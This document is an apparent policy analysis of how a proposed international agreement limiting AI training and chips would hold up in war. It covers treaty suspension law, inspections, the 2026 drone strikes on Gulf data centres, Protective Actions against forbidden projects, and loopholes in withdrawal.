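If a treaty doesn't mention war, general international law applies. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (2011) are the fullest statement of that law. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its articles are not binding in themselves. Under their basic rule, war doesn't automatically end or suspend a treaty, either between enemies or between a state at war and a neutral one.

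If a treaty has a clause on war, that clause determines whether the treaty continues in wartime. If not, lawyers interpret the rest of the text, and then consider the treaty's subject, the number of members, and the scale and length of the war. An annex lists kinds of treaty that usually continue, such as those on human rights and the environment.

Arms control treaties are not on the list. An AI agreement might partly qualify because it would create a technical body, and the list includes treaties that set up international organisations. But this is a stronger argument for keeping the body in existence than for keeping the limits on chips in force.

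In its *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), the International Law Commission explains that it deliberately avoided a general presumption that treaties continue. It also observes that drafters rarely state how war should affect their treaty, and calls doing so "a practice worth encouraging".

A state defending itself may suspend any part of a treaty that is incompatible with its self-defence, but an aggressor may not suspend a treaty if it would benefit from doing so. Both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves, and often no court can decide between them in time.

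Suspension can also be much faster than withdrawal. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state's notice takes effect when the other members receive it, although they may object, which leaves the dispute open. A government that wanted to leave the MIRI agreement quickly would therefore claim a right to suspend it, to avoid the 12-month wait for withdrawal.

In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines because of its war with Russia. The treaty has no suspension clause, and it delays any withdrawal by a state at war until the fighting ends. Other members objected, but this had no effect. An AI agreement should expressly forbid suspension, but Ukraine's case suggests that a state fighting for its survival might suspend it anyway.

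The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties separately allows a member to suspend its own duties if another member's serious breach radically changes every member's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example. If China trained a forbidden model, the United States could claim the right to train one too, which would lead to two dangerous projects.

The Vienna Convention lets a treaty replace this rule with its own. Article XI of the MIRI draft lists the responses to a violation but doesn't prohibit Parties from responding with the same violation. The agreement could let Parties cut off a violator's chip supplies and cloud access while keeping their own limits on training.

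Verification may stop before anyone openly breaks a limit. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but they stopped exchanging most of their data, and inspections, paused during the pandemic, never resumed. A state at war might likewise promise not to train a forbidden model while refusing to let anyone check.

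### Bans that continue in war and bans that don't

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to make, hold or use chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has almost the same wording. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war, but many states joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind. The newer wording rules out that condition. A member can still withdraw from either convention, so the promise binds it only while it remains a member.

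The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids nuclear-armed states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, but NATO planned for allied pilots to deliver some American bombs in wartime. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) reprints the answers American officials prepared to their allies' questions about this. The officials argued that keeping American bombs in an allied country involved no transfer until a decision was made to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling".

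The United States showed these answers to the Soviet Union in April 1967. According to Alberque's timeline, it published them on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature. Many NPT members still object to NATO's arrangements. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid a similar dispute by requiring states to publish their interpretations before anyone signs.

The American reading would be especially dangerous in an AI treaty because the treaty would lapse when a government decided on war, before any fighting began. A government can decide this alone and in secret, so it could train a forbidden model for weeks before its first attack and argue that the agreement no longer applied.

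### Chips, inspectors and weights in wartime

The table considers a case in which a Party is at war and its army wants more computing power. It compares the MIRI draft with an agreement that adds "under any circumstances" to the same duties, and with one that lapses in war.

| What the Party does | MIRI draft as written | Same duties "under any circumstances" | Agreement lapses in war |
|---|---|---|---|
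| Takes over a declared data centre to run existing models | Allowed if monitoring continues | Allowed if monitoring continues | Allowed without monitoring |
| Moves chips to a bunker | Probably allowed as an emergency transfer | Probably allowed as an emergency transfer | Allowed |
| Expels inspectors | Violation, unless it can justify suspension | Violation | Allowed |
| Trains a model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Violation, unless it can justify suspension | Violation | Allowed |
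| Sends model weights to an ally | No specific rule | No specific rule | Allowed |

Requisitioning a data centre would not by itself be a serious problem. The MIRI draft puts few limits on inference and does not restrict who owns the chips, so an army could take over a declared site and run existing models there, provided that inspectors stayed.

Moving the chips would be much harder to control. The emergency exception covers transfers for "safety or security reasons", which clearly include the threat of an air raid. A government could spread thousands of chips among bunkers in the first week of a war. It could then argue that reporting their new locations wasn't "practicable" until the war ended.

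The government would have a good reason to stay silent if it was fighting the United States or China. The technical body must pass everything it receives to those two states, so a prompt report would give the enemy a list of targets. One solution is to send the locations to inspectors from neutral countries who are barred from sharing them during the war. Another is for the government to deposit a hash of the list immediately and reveal the list later, though the hash couldn't show that the list was complete.

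In a war between the United States and China, each would almost certainly expel the other's nationals working in its data centres. Inspectors from other countries might be able to stay. IAEA staff have worked at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022, although Russian forces occupy it. International inspectors also supervised the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria during its civil war. In both cases, whoever controlled the site had agreed to let them in.

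The MIRI draft requires operators to switch off chips if inspectors can no longer tell what they are doing. An army that depends on those chips would refuse. A more realistic wartime rule might keep the training ban but let inspectors check some sites later, using sealed power recorders that run throughout the war. The recorders would miss small training runs and reveal large ones too late to stop them, but they would give other governments evidence after the war.

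The draft does not ban sending weights to an ally even in peacetime, so adding "under any circumstances" would change nothing. Negotiators would first have to ban transfers, and they should make sure the ban applies in wartime, because an ally could keep a copy of the weights after returning them, which it could not do with a borrowed bomb.

### Military use in peacetime

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy excludes "matters relating to national defence". Members also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The exclusion made the convention easier to sign, and it does limited damage because most of the convention concerns how public authorities and companies treat people.

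The same exclusion in a chip agreement would leave little to enforce, because a government could transfer its largest cluster to the defence ministry. MIRI's draft has no such exclusion. Its limits on training, chips and research apply to each Party and everyone in its jurisdiction, including armed forces and intelligence agencies.

The draft lets armed forces use permitted models as they like, for example to choose targets or plan cyberattacks. This is a reasonable compromise for an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence. The United States and China would be much less likely to accept a treaty that also regulated how they fight, and other negotiations deal with autonomous weapons.

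The draft allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, which makes military data centres harder to check. The version in *If Anyone Builds It* asks Parties to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. If armed forces followed this rule, inspectors could examine the AI chips without entering rooms that hold other military systems.

The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state remove nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the NPT permits, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must make an arrangement with the agency and promise not to use the material in weapons, but ordinary inspections stop while the material is in that military use. An agreement on AI chips should avoid a similar clause, because it would create a legal way to take chips out of monitoring.

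The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a method called managed access for inspecting sensitive sites. Officials may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers before inspectors enter. But if they restrict access, they must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the site complies. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to military data centres.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

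Data centres became targets in the 2026 war with Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and on 1 March Iran sent Shahed 136 drones against two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Amazon's cloud division confirmed that both sites were "directly struck" and said that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the attacks as the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

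An Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain again around the start of April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies in the region, according to Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. The Guards claimed another strike there on 21 July, calling the site the "digital eye" of the US military's regional command, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). American or Israeli forces also reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran in March, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

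Months after the attacks, Amazon's cloud division has been unable to restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three data zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. Amazon had spread its services over several sites so that one could fail without interrupting them, but the attacks damaged too many sites at once.

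Whether the strikes were legal depends mainly on how armed forces were using the buildings. A data centre is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite advantage. Just Security concludes that running military AI or storing intelligence would be enough to make a data centre a lawful target, but that the owner's contract with an army or the past training of a military model there would not.

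Most lawyers think that an attacker must treat a building as civilian if there is doubt about its status. Iranian state television said the Guards had struck "to identify the role" of the data centres in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish that role beforehand. No public evidence shows that armed forces were using these sites. The security researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful.

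States disagree about how to treat data centres that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel consider the whole building a military target, so an attacker need not count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh that loss against the military advantage and spare the civilian servers where feasible. Under either view, a bank that shares a building with military AI could lose its servers in a lawful attack.

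SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets. It also asks governments and operators to take precautions to keep the centres from becoming lawful targets. The second request is easier to satisfy, since armed forces are unlikely to give up a useful target while their enemy is using it.

These attacks show that gathering chips in a few large declared sites, as the MIRI draft proposes, would make them easier to bomb as well as easier to inspect. The United States and China would both receive the full register of covered clusters, which would show them many sites too small for satellites to find.

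The agreement could reduce the danger to civilians by requiring separate buildings for military and civilian AI. UNIDIR asks whether the duty to protect civilians already requires this. Separation would also help inspectors, who could apply managed access to military sites and ordinary checks everywhere else. Armed forces might object that separation would show an enemy which buildings to attack.

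Bombing also makes chips harder to count. After a fire, a government could remove the working chips and report that all of them had burned. MIRI's rule that broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction would help, but inspectors may not be able to identify what is left. The agreement could require the owner to leave the wreckage in place until inspectors arrive, unless rescuers need to move it, and treat any chips the inspectors can't find as missing rather than destroyed.

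### A promise not to attack

An agreement between India and Pakistan could serve as a model for protecting data centres. In 1988 they promised not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations, or to help anyone else do so. The agreement took effect in 1991. They have exchanged lists of the installations it covers, with coordinates, every January since 1992, despite repeated crises and the Kargil war of 1999.

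The pact is short and has no inspectors. Each side decides which installations to list, and any it leaves off are harder for the other to avoid. This gives both governments a reason to be honest, although neither can check whether the other's list is complete. An AI agreement would already have a register of data centres, so Parties could promise not to bomb the listed sites or launch cyberattacks on them.

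Bombing a reactor can spread radiation over both countries, so India and Pakistan each protect themselves by keeping their promise. The comparison with data centres is seriously limited because destroying one has no such effect on the attacker, and if the centre helps the enemy choose targets, the military advantage may be large. A similar promise would therefore be more credible for civilian data centres that armed forces don't use.

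Protecting declared data centres would conflict with Protective Actions unless the agreement explained which rule came first. Sites could keep their protection as long as inspectors had access and found no forbidden training. This would give owners a reason to declare their data centres, and a government that expelled inspectors would know it was giving up the protection.

### Force against a forbidden project

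Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any Party take Protective Actions against a state or group, inside or outside the agreement, that is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to. The Party needs "credible evidence", and the action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in urgent cases, the Party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying data centres.

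To limit abuse, the draft requires the attacking state to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The state may not use the attack to change a government, take resources or annex territory. Other Parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards.

The main legal objection is that the UN Charter prohibits force between states, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Article 51 recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also claim a right to act against an imminent attack, but training a model is not an armed attack, however dangerous the result might be. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which was meant to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons.

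The MIRI draft can't change the UN Charter, which takes priority over other treaties. States that never joined the agreement have not consented to attacks on their territory. Parties have consented in general terms, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can authorise future attacks on itself in advance. The African Union's founding treaty allows intervention in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but it requires a decision by the Union's assembly, whereas the MIRI draft would leave the first decision to a single state.

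That state could also use the clause as a pretext. Because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, a hostile government could point to a million-dollar training run and claim that the formal condition for using force had been met. The proportionality requirement should rule out an air strike in such a case, but the attacker would judge proportionality for itself before acting.

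Review afterwards would do little to restrain the two strongest members, the United States and China, because each could veto Executive Council findings against itself. *If Anyone Builds It* proposed a better arrangement, in which a 15-member council could decide by majority and had to report each action to all the Parties.

Scher and colleagues reply that the threat of force would exist even if the agreement didn't mention it, because governments that feared superintelligence would try to stop its development. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly expects states to threaten sabotage even without a treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit clause makes the threat clearer and so deters better, particularly against leaders who think superintelligence would benefit them. A clause also lets the drafters set limits on force that an unwritten threat would not have.

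This is a good reason to mention force, but a weaker reason to let each Party decide alone when to use it. Scher and colleagues hope that disputes will be resolved quickly enough for states to wait for a ruling. An accused Party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Ten thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, before the first deadline, although a much larger run would take long enough to allow a vote. A wider council could decide on force in those slower cases. Single states could act before a decision only to interrupt a run, for example by cutting its power.

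Even limited action could escalate. The draft calls on Parties not to regard a Protective Action as provocative, but a nuclear-armed state is unlikely to see the bombing of its data centres that way. Cyber sabotage could also escalate, because the victim may not know whether the target was a training run or its military command. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals from a US–China expert dialogue that would address this danger, including a military hotline for AI incidents and a rule that only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems.

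Neither government has endorsed these proposals, and either could refuse to answer a hotline. Chinese officials refused to take American calls when a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. At a minimum, a state that took a Protective Action should have to use an agreed channel to tell the target what it was attacking and when it would stop. The draft requires a public statement, but allows the attacker to delay it for security reasons.

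Force may also destroy the verification that the agreement depends on. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes damaged Iran's known facilities, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA and inspectors left. The agency could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months later.

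Protective Actions would work best against a single large data centre at a known location, which is also the kind of site governments could most easily stop by other means. A hidden project spread over many small buildings would be much harder to bomb, and copies of the weights could survive elsewhere. The threat might still deter a government from starting such a project, particularly if it thought an employee might report it.

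### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft makes withdrawal more demanding than the nuclear treaty it partly imitates.

| Rule | Non-Proliferation Treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three months | 12 months |
| Explanation | To all Parties and the Security Council | None required |
| Equipment | No duty to give it up | Hand over or permanently disable covered clusters and chipmaking equipment |
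| Checks before exit | Ordinary inspections continue | Inspectors must certify that the state can't develop or run dangerous AI |
| After exit | Security Council may act | Protective Actions remain possible |

Before the NPT opened for signature, American officials warned that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then use the exit clause to leave and quickly build weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). MIRI's proposed duty to give up chips and equipment directly addresses this problem.

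North Korea's exit shows how a government might avoid that duty. In March 1993 it gave three months' notice of withdrawal from the NPT, but suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. In December 2002 it removed the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. The next month it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. NPT members never formally agreed whether this withdrawal was valid.

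The MIRI draft doesn't prevent the same trick. A state could give notice, suspend it after 364 days, then resume it years later and leave a day after that. The agreement should specify that a suspended notice lapses, so that withdrawing later requires a new 12-month notice. It should also require a public explanation, so that other Parties can respond to the grievance.

A more serious problem is that the draft doesn't specify when during the 12 months the chips must leave. A withdrawing state could cooperate for eleven months, then expel the inspectors and keep all its chips. North Korea took three years and nine months to go from announcing its withdrawal to testing a nuclear weapon, but a state with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days and 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. If it stopped cooperating on the day it gave notice, it could complete three 10²⁷ FLOP runs before its membership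 ended.

The agreement should require a withdrawing state to switch off its covered clusters within days and to surrender or disable them on a fixed schedule. A state that gave notice and then changed its mind would lose the use of its clusters in the meantime, which might discourage governments from using notice of withdrawal as a bargaining tactic. A state that refused to comply would at least reveal its intentions while it was still a member and others had a clear legal basis to respond.

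Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for making a departing state give up its equipment. Nuclear trade provides a partial one. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged exporters to require the return of nuclear material and equipment if the buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chip sellers could include the same requirement in their contracts, although a government determined to keep the chips could still refuse access to the data centre.

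The rule would be hardest to apply to the two leading members. American AI computing capacity was equivalent to at least 14 million H100s at the end of 2025, and replacing it at that year's prices would cost more than $400 billion. An American government that had decided to leave would be very unlikely to destroy that hardware or hand it to a custodian that China had approved. If either country left, the other would probably follow, because it would not want to stay bound while its main rival trained larger models.

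Sanctions and the threat of force are the draft's remaining barriers to withdrawal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea. Sanctions would hurt most states more, because AI chips wear out and a country without its own chip factories has to import replacements. But that effect would take years, and a state could finish a dangerous training run within weeks.

Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options that they leave out of the draft text. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. They could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize the chips if a state withdrew. But an enemy could use the switches to shut down hospitals and banks at the start of a war, and UNIDIR warns that states at war may attack data centres on neutral territory if their enemies depend on them.

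A third option is licensed chips like those in Aguirre's plan, with several governments having to approve each renewal. This seems safer than a remote switch because nothing stops until a licence expires, so governments would have time to correct a mistake. But the licences would have to be short. A state with 100,000 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with one month left on its licences, enough to train a leading model, and 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with one day left, over eight times MIRI's limit.
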